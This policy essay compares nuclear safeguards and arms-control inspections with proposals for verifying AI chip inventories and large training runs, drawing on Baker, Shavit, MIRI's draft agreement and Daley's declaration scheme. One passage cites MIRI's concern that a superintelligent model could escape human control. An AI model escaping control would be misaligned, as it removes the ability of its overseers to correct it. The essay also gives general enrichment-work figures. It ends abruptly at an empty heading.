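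Accounting for chips begins at the factory, where the state declares the plant, its machines and its output, and instruments on the machines give inspectors an independent count. Inspectors also compare the plant's purchases of materials with its reported production, and check the building against its drawings for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. To catch unreported chips, Baker would borrow from US-Soviet missile treaties. Under those treaties, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived near a total of three missile assembly plants, watched the fences and checked everything large enough to contain a banned missile. But a packaged chip fits in a briefcase, so the same method would require much closer searches. New START also dropped these teams, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

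Each chip needs a unique identifier. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, and inspectors can read it electronically or by eye. The IAEA tracks fuel assemblies by serial number, and inspectors under several missile treaties tracked missiles the same way. The identifier also has to be hard to forge, or an owner could sell a chip and put its number on a dummy. The IAEA's individually marked seals are a better model for this than plain serial numbers.

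Chips are then shipped, often more than once. A factory makes silicon wafers that each hold many chips, and other plants cut and package them. There are more of these plants than factories, so Shavit wants a chain of custody in which the most recent holder is responsible for any chips that go missing. Baker would put cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles that carry the chips. He also adapts the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which an operator reports a delivery and keeps it in place for a fixed time. Inspectors may arrive at short notice during that time. Under a similar rule, a data center could not explain every missing chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

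At the data center, the operator adds the chip to the site's declared list, and cameras and floor-plan checks help show that it stays there. The rule that data-center chips may be kept only in certain places also comes from missile treaties. It makes violations easier to prove, because a chip found anywhere else breaks the rule whatever its owner was doing with it.

Inspectors check the list in both directions. They pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. They also count the chips in a room and look up some of their identifiers, in case the owner has more than it declared. Colleagues watch the exits so that nobody moves chips between rooms during the visit. Random checks work well on items like these. If an operator has declared 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them, inspectors who ask for 230 at random have a 90% chance of asking for at least one that is gone. An inspector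 at a plutonium plant could not tell a 1% loss from measurement error.

When a chip reaches the end of its life, inspectors would watch its destruction, as American and Soviet inspectors did under the treaty that eliminated more than 2,600 intermediate-range missiles. Baker also suggests that owners could store old chips until they are obsolete. This would not work for plutonium, which remains usable for thousands of years. Chips would probably also take a long time to become obsolete, since a determined developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them.

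Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites, and at least three against tampering with chips at declared ones. He estimates that some of these layers would each catch at least 90% of attempts, but nobody has run such a system. Missile inspectors made between 10 and 28 visits a year under each treaty, to weapons that armies guard and seldom move. Data center staff, however, routinely replace failed chips, so a chip register would produce many innocent discrepancies that inspectors would need to settle quickly. Inspectors would also still have to find undeclared chips.

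*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent method for detecting a harmful AI outcome before it happens. A count of chips meets that standard, but it establishes only where the chips are. A government worried about a rival's training runs also wants to know what the chips have been used for.

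### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the technical scheme that Baker's chip accounts build on. It would let a government, or a rival government, confirm that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a forbidden training run. While a model trains, each chip holds some of the model's weights in memory. Software built into the chip would pause it at random moments, copy those weights and record a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the weights. The owner would also keep a record of each training run, including the data, settings and weights at intermediate points. When inspectors chose a chip, the owner would have to produce the training record that matches the fingerprint, and the two sides would re-run small parts of the training to confirm that the record is genuine. Inspectors could then see how much compute the run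 used and whether it broke any other rule.

Like stray particles in an enrichment plant, the fingerprints would let an inspector detect work that ended weeks earlier. But a chip's owner can try to disable the log, whereas a plant sheds particles regardless of what its operator wants. Shavit therefore wants inspectors to examine a sample of chips by hand rather than rely on remote reports, because most attacks on the hardware damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a secure method for confirming a training record, and he presents the scheme as a list of problems to solve.

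Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because one chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Shavit calculates the sample size for a world with ten million AI chips, each performing 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP that lasts thirty days would occupy about 1,300 of them, or one in 7,800. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one, inspectors must check about 2.3 × 7,800, or 18,000, every thirty days. They must check about 5% more because some chips will not have saved a fingerprint that month, which brings the total to about 230,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

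The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. A fingerprint from before the limit doesn't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so the run must continue long enough past the limit to leave fingerprints that do. Shavit suggests setting the working threshold lower to compensate. The scheme also misses the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold by 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features. Shavit accepts that if a forbidden run succeeds, people could copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. He wants to stop dangerous models from being created because he thinks policing everyone's personal computer would be unethical.

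### MIRI's report and draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has taken these ideas furthest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the US and China could check each other's compliance. In their approach, countries would rely more on tracking chips and the chip supply chain than on searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many sites, so a search for one huge building could miss it.

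Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which states could start doing immediately. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by exchanging messages with servers around the world, because the response times limit how far it can be from each server. Owners would not have to admit inspectors, but each chip would sign its messages with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Most of the mechanisms in the report need years of research. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology, so states that want an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

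MIRI's draft agreement is much more restrictive than a register. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the US and China that would enforce these limits:

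- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

Developers have already released models of the kind the ban would cover. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Some critics want lower limits for nuclear material too. According to Baker, they argue that a bomb could need only between an eighth and a half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

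The limit on unmonitored chips fits the ban on large runs well. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 16 of them at full speed would need almost two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 in about a week, so small groups could evade the approval rule with chips they are allowed to keep at home.

Declared data centers are a greater worry. Ten thousand H100s at full speed perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month, which would be far too slow for such a run, so the draft gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips until better technology is ready. Scher and colleagues concede that letting chips exist leaves other states little time to react if a country openly breaks the agreement. If states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft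 leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI.

The draft also requires states to find the chips that already exist. Some proposals would track only new chips, on the grounds that they will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not fall as the number of monitored chips grows. The draft restricts research into better training methods too, because such methods would let developers do more with the compute they are still allowed. The IAEA doesn't police bomb design in this way, although the US restricts the publication of nuclear research.

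*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart's report, including identity checks on buyers and quotas on chip production. Like MIRI, it does not claim that governments are ready to agree to such measures. MIRI suggests building up to its agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, an approach similar to the small first system that Baker recommends.

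### How big the job would be

The IAEA safeguards roughly 1,400 facilities and other locations and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Baker compared the 2,900 inspections the IAEA made in each of 2019 and 2020 with estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, only some of which held advanced AI chips. Those estimates predate the recent building boom, and the number of sites to inspect depends mostly on how many chips each one holds. If the world had ten million AI chips, as in Shavit's example, and kept 100,000 at each site, inspectors would have 100 sites to cover. With 10,000 chips per site, there would be 1,000 sites, and monthly visits would total 12,000 a year, about four times what the IAEA does now. With 16 chips per site, there would be 625,000 sites. Any workable scheme would have to bring chips together in large facilities, as MIRI's draft does.

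The compute threshold matters just as much. The smaller the forbidden run, the larger the sample inspectors need. Shavit's 232 inspectors would become about 2,300 if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, instead of 10^25. Permanent teams could replace much of the sampling, but they would require many more people. If each of 1,000 data centers had 30 monitors, as the missile plants did, the agency would need 30,000.

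Money is a smaller problem. At the price in MIRI's draft, ten million H100s would cost about $310 billion, while the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Even an agency with ten times that budget would cost only about half a percent of the chips' value each year. Baker estimates that interruptions from nuclear inspections reduce gross world product by about 0.002%, and that interruptions from chip inspections would reduce it by 0.006% even if AI chips produced all of the world's output. He calls these estimates extremely rough and warns that the cost could be much higher if inspectors had to stop production at the chip factories.

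## The view that monitoring can warn of a large training run but not contain its result

A register of chips and monthly samples could reveal a forbidden training run, but perhaps only after the developer had the weights and could copy them. People who take a middle position accept this limit and want monitoring only to let each government know what its rival is training while there is still time to respond. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes such an arrangement in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article in War on the Rocks.

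### A bargain about warning

In Daley's reference case, the United States and China agree not to carry out any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips unless they declare it in advance and accept monitoring. Each government would require its AI labs, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Daley limits the case to two countries for simplicity, but says a real agreement would also need the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

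Daley calls a declaration rule a weaker bargain than a cap, which would require each government to give up models it wants and trust that its rival had done the same. A declaration rule lets both continue developing and requires them to give up only secrecy about their largest runs. In return, neither has to plan around its worst guess about the other.

Both governments would want this bargain only if they expect development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each must also think that, if its rival discovered a secret run, the emergency race that followed would harm it more than the secrecy had helped. If a lead could be decisive, the government that is behind would still welcome warning, but the one ahead would give away its advantage by agreeing. Daley assumes these conditions hold without arguing for them.

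The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits Daley's view that nobody can count on a lead. But American leaders speak of the lead as something to protect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, President Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

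So far, the two governments have agreed to much less than Daley's reference case. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, and in November they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither understanding covers declaring training runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country. Daley's scheme would need similar rules and a similar threshold for training runs, so the channel could be a first step toward it. McGuire suspects the September results are already close to the most the relationship allows.

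Any scheme with real inspection would also go against a long trend away from independent verification. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of only two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### The feedback loop

Daley's main claim is that in AI, solving one of the familiar problems of verification can make another worse. To check a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize compute and which sites do national-security work. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Politicians and agencies whose consent the agreement needs will then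 point to the doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying.

Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder to reach, because the software that helps an inspector spot a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from harmless records. An inspector might learn from routine reports how often a lab runs experiments, and from a pattern of chip outages how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records with the AI systems of five years from now, so it will judge the risk of access by the worst case.

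This argument is about incentives, and there is no AI agreement on which to test it. Arms control has sometimes escaped the loop, as it did with the soft covers used in New START inspections. The main question is whether anyone can build an equivalent for data centers, which Daley calls conjecture when the adversary is a state.

He proposes three ways to slow the loop, though he doesn't expect them to break it:

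- Designers should build monitoring so that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.
- A panel that both sides trust should test possible evasions in advance and publish how much doubt remains, without publishing instructions for cheating.
- Scientists from both sides should test equipment together before their governments settle into negotiating positions.

The precedent for joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

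### Three inspections or seven

Daley's example of a political judgment that looks technical comes from the negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send spies. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again offering three.

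President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that April that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, which survives in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that the two sides also hadn't agreed how inspectors would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first, while the West wanted to settle the procedures first. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, there was also a misunderstanding about the number. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections in informal talks held without an interpreter, but the Soviet side came away believing he had offered two to four.

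On July 15, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. American agencies began preparing a new series of underground tests the same month.

Daley argues that neither number came from a seismologist. This is mostly right, although science did affect the range. American seismologists had found by 1962 that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had assumed, which helped bring the American demand down. But seismology could not settle whether the number should be three or seven. Suppose that 70 tremors a year look suspicious, that one is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would find the test about 4% of the time and seven visits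 10% of the time, both poor odds. If ten of the 70 are secret tests, three visits would find at least one of them 37% of the time and seven visits 68% of the time. The extra visits therefore matter much more to a government worried about a series of tests than to one that thinks a single test would be intolerable.

Opponents of the ban could also exploit real uncertainty. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Daley expects a similar dispute over how large a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

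### When a warning comes too late

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection deadlines in the nuclear system should roughly match the conversion times. The IAEA does not include transporting the material or assembling the device in those times, so other governments have slightly longer to react. American law sets a stricter standard for some exports. When officials decide whether another country may reprocess American-supplied fuel in a new plant, the section of the U.S. Code titled *Subsequent arrangements* requires them to give foremost consideration to whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of a finished device.

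Governments have not always kept to such standards. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes the way the United States applied its law between 1978 and 1996 as systematic dismantling. But with fissile material there is at least a stage between the theft and the bomb when a warning is useful.

AI has no such stage after training. Once the run ends, someone can copy the weights within minutes, so any response has to come during the run. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after it ends "provides information, not a warning".

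The time inspectors have to catch an undeclared run depends on the number of chips and on the threshold, because the run breaks no rule until it passes the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, such a run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second would last 58 days and pass the threshold on the sixth, leaving inspectors 52 days. On 100,000 chips, the same run would pass the threshold after 28 hours and finish about ten days later. Inspectors who checked once a month would miss the run during those ten days about two times in three. A lower threshold would give them slightly more time but many more harmless runs to monitor.

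Stopping a run late may not achieve much either. Developers save copies of the unfinished weights during training to recover from crashes. If a government forced a halt when the run was 80% complete, the operator would already have a model somewhat weaker than the planned one, and could move the saved copy elsewhere and continue training.

| Moment | What inspectors must detect | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Response that could still matter |
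|---|---|---|---|
| Months or years before the run | Missing chips, or an undeclared data center under construction | Construction of a secret enrichment plant | Demand a visit, stop chip sales, threaten penalties |
| The run passes the threshold | An undeclared run, within hours or days | Diversion of material from a declared plant | Demand a pause and send inspectors |
| The run continues | The breach, and where the operator keeps saved copies | Conversion into weapon parts, which takes a week to a year | Stop the run, secure the copies, begin emergency preparations |
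| The run ends | The location of the weights, before anyone copies them | Assembly of the device | Guard the file, if the operator cooperates |
| Someone has copied the weights | Nothing that would prevent the spread | A finished bomb | Prepare defenses, train an equivalent model, limit the chips available to run copies |

The best time to act is before the run starts, but this works mainly against undeclared sites. A declared data center already has the chips for legitimate reasons, and preparations for a forbidden run there look like ordinary business. Daley therefore wants chips that report on their use during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that increase in steps.

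### Replies from both sides

Warning is of little use if nobody can act on it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) recounts how Iklé went on to distinguish responses that merely restore the earlier military balance from those that punish. If the injured country only restores the balance, the cheater gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off if caught. Punishment works better but requires the injured country to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé doubted that countries would do this.

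In Daley's case, restoring the balance would mean training an equivalent model, and the cheater would stay ahead until the rival had finished. The penalties he suggests, such as closer inspection or loss of market access, might deter a government that expected a modest gain, but they would not deter one that expected a decisive lead. Roberts is somewhat more hopeful than Iklé about enforcement because by 2001 states had built many bodies for handling violations. But he observes that countries seldom punish cheating that doesn't threaten them.

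The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that specializes in nuclear deterrence, objects that China is behind in leading models and hardware and therefore gains when everyone else slows down. It also argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so the counting and capping used for weapons don't suit it. These objections apply more to a cap than to Daley's case, which slows nobody directly. Still, advance declarations would tell the trailing country when the leader was about to pull further ahead, so the leader would give up more than it received.

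Supporters of a cap have the opposite complaint, that Daley's rules would do too little. Researchers at MIRI worry that a superintelligent model would escape human control, and giving a rival government advance notice does little to prevent that. Both countries could follow Daley's rules, declare larger and larger runs, and still train the model that MIRI's draft agreement is meant to prevent. Daley could answer that a cap is out of reach at present, and that declarations would give governments records and trained staff that a cap would need. A cap would also need equally fast warning.

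## How far control of fissile material itself succeeded

Supporters of a cap and supporters of declarations both cite nuclear safeguards as evidence that states can check each other's compliance. Those safeguards have worked well at sites that governments have declared and poorly elsewhere.

Comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, began about fifty years ago. Baker knows of no state that has since tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. He bases this on finding no such case in his sources, which would also not include a state that succeeded and kept it secret. South Korea and Yugoslavia reportedly diverted tiny amounts, far below what safeguards aim to detect. Iraq came closer to a serious diversion. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, its government planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, and dropped the plan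 only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment the weapon needed.

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None obtained a weapon while a member, although North Korea did after it left. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that ordinary safeguards did not detect.

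It is unclear how much accountancy steered these states away from declared material. A government that knows inspectors are counting its uranium has a reason to make more elsewhere. But Syria and Libya had little declared material worth taking anyway, and a secret plant can supply material for bombs year after year instead of the single batch a diversion yields. Counting probably did deter diversion, since Iraq turned to it only when war was likely and discovery mattered less.

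The negotiators who designed the agreements around 1970 largely left secret plants out of them. According to experts whom Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence services to find and report such plants, and thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle anyway. They also doubted that governments would accept inspectors with wide access, or that inspectors had any good way to search.

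### Who found the secret sites

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, and found its accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on several ways of enriching uranium, partly in neighboring buildings. Outsiders learned the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers than they normally have. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying huge magnets out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The magnets belonged to calutrons, machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium in the Second World War and later declassified.

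In North Korea, inspectors found the first evidence of undeclared plutonium separation themselves. In 1992, the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Plutonium slowly produces americium, so analysts could estimate when North Korea had separated each sample, and they found several dates. American satellite photographs then pointed to two undeclared waste sites that might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The IAEA demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

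Syria's reactor became known because Israel bombed it in 2007. Inspectors arrived the following year, after Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building, but still found particles of processed uranium. Western intelligence agencies named three other suspect sites. Baker notes that the IAEA never used its power to demand a special inspection in Syria, a step governments consider appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation.

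An Iranian dissident group publicly named the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, although Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. In 2009, Iran told the agency about another plant, at Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that they knew. Inspectors later took swipe samples at three more suspect sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

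By Baker's count, intelligence tips were the main or only reason the IAEA began investigating undeclared sites in three of these four countries. Iraq is the exception, because the agency was acting there under its special powers. Four cases are a small sample, and nearly all involve countries without an Additional Protocol in force. Baker also attributes the North Korean case to tips, which is right for the waste sites but omits the plutonium samples that had already raised suspicion.

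Intelligence agencies make mistakes too. They missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had revived it, but inspectors found no evidence of this and showed that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. Inspectors can use tips to decide where to look, and can check whether a tip is true in a way that other governments will believe.

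The stronger rules adopted after Iraq have a better record, though the evidence is limited. Baker knows of no state that has built or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while an Additional Protocol applied to it. Iran did carry out some undeclared work with nuclear material in that period, and the swipe samples revealed it. The agency is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared activity. In 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

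### Centrifuge drawings were copyable too

The bomb's basic physics stayed secret for only a few years, and the best way to make its fuel later leaked too. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company owned by British, Dutch and German interests. At the end of 1975 he took copies of centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan. Pakistan built an enrichment plant from the designs and had weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s.

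From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of engineers and middlemen in Europe, Asia and the Middle East sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges of a second-generation type. Each could perform roughly five separative work units a year, so together they could have enriched enough uranium for about nine significant quantities annually. The network also gave Libya drawings of a warhead.

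In October 2003, American and British intelligence helped to intercept a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. After years of buying, Libya had assembled only small groups of test centrifuges. It had more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate, mostly bought decades earlier, but no working plant to turn it into the gas that centrifuges need. The network had supplied about 1.7 tonnes of that gas, which contained less than half of one significant quantity of uranium-235.

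Iran's experience was similar but ended differently. It bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and announced its first uranium enriched to reactor grade in 2006. In those 19 years, it had to obtain special metals, pumps and bearings, often despite export controls, and learn to keep centrifuges from destroying themselves at high speed. Carl Robichaud, who runs grants on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan. That seems generous, since his network traded for well over a decade and both Iran and North Korea ended up with enrichment plants, though the controls did delay both countries considerably.

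Controls on information were much less successful. In the 2000s, Swiss investigators found electronic plans for nuclear weapons on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but copies of some later turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. Nobody could establish how many other copies existed.

The nuclear system mostly failed to contain information that people could copy, such as centrifuge drawings. It survived this failure because a buyer of drawings still needed thousands of precisely made machines, a supply of uranium gas and years of practice. Training methods and the code that implements them are the AI counterpart of those drawings. Someone who steals them still needs the chips for a large training run, so hardware controls could slow the thief much as they slowed Libya. A thief who takes the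 model weights can skip the training run, and nothing Khan sold gave buyers a comparable shortcut.

### Smaller plants with fainter signs

The centrifuge designs that Khan spread also made secret plants harder to detect. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more often because they are lighter. A single pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%, so a plant making weapon-grade uranium needs several thousand passes in sequence, with compressors to push the gas through each one. A centrifuge separates the isotopes much better in each step, so a few dozen steps are enough.

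| To enrich one significant quantity a year from natural uranium | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per separative work unit | about 2,500 kWh | about 50 kWh |
| Average power for 5,400 units a year | about 1,500 kW | about 30 kW |
| Steps in sequence | several thousand | a few dozen |

The difference was larger in practice than the table suggests, because diffusion plants had to be enormous to work efficiently. The wartime K-25 building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered about 18 hectares. France's Georges Besse plant could use the output of three large nuclear reactors next to it. The centrifuge plant that replaced it needs about a fiftieth as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment.

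A secret centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year could use less power than a supermarket. It would need about 1,100 machines, each with a capacity of five separative work units a year. If each machine took up a square meter, including its share of the aisles, the hall would also be about the size of a supermarket. The same work would take 6,000 first-generation Iranian machines, which would use more power and fill a hall nearly as large as a football pitch. That hall would still fit in an ordinary factory or inside a mountain, as at Fordow.

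Even a large plant could go undiscovered, though. In 1983, Argentina surprised American intelligence by announcing that it had built a diffusion plant in Patagonia. But diffusion plants were at least large and hot enough for satellites to detect. To find centrifuge plants, analysts depend more on informants, intercepted messages and records of who is buying special steel and pumps.

### Iran's unverified stockpile

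The IAEA's routine inspections continue in most countries. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states. In Iran, however, the agency has lost track of material it had already measured.

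The IAEA's June 2026 report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from operating records. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States attacked them on 22 June. Inspectors, who had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, stopped work when the attacks began, and the IAEA withdrew them from the country by the end of the month.

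By the IAEA's measure, the stock is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, which would take little work. Starting from about 49 kg of 60% material, and leaving waste that is still 20% uranium-235, a plant needs only about 62 separative work units to produce one significant quantity at 90%. Producing the same amount from natural uranium takes about 5,400, so Iran had already done roughly 99% of the work. In principle, 170 of its first-generation machines, few enough to fit in a workshop, could produce that quantity in about five months, and the same number of machines with five times the capacity could do it in under a month in a similar space.

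Inspectors briefly regained some access after an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, and visited Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station, and several other undamaged facilities (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran ended the agreement that November, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Bushehr was the only site that inspectors visited in the quarter before the board's meeting in November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, the highly enriched uranium had gone unverified for 17 months, although the detection goal was one month.

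Grossi wrote that month that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted nothing, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not mean the agency found that Iran had diverted material. Some of the material may lie under rubble, and the agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the stock, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

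Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It told the agency about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented them. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels but that nobody has confirmed its location.

Iran's centrifuge records may be more instructive for designers of a chip register than its uranium records. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the centrifuge workshops covered by the 2015 nuclear deal, and in June 2022 it removed the remaining monitoring equipment. The IAEA (2025) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the number of centrifuges and could not restore it. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium and compare the result with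 the earlier figure of 440.9 kg, though there would probably be disputes about how much the bombing had buried. Inspectors have no such figure for the centrifuges Iran has made since 2021. A chip register would have the same weakness if inspectors could not monitor the chip factories for a few years, even if they later regained access to every declared data center.

### What governments did with the findings

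In September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, since Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto any sanctions.

The other response was military, and it ended the inspections. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Israel's attack in June 2025 began a day after the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. Iran's envoy says the timing proves a hidden agenda. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that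 the agency can't demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes.

Iran had broken its obligations well before the bombing, so the bombing doesn't excuse its refusal. But other governments will have noticed that a country can declare its sites, admit inspectors almost daily and then have those sites bombed. A government asked to declare the locations of its largest data centers could reasonably worry about giving its rivals a list of targets.

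### Which successes the material explains

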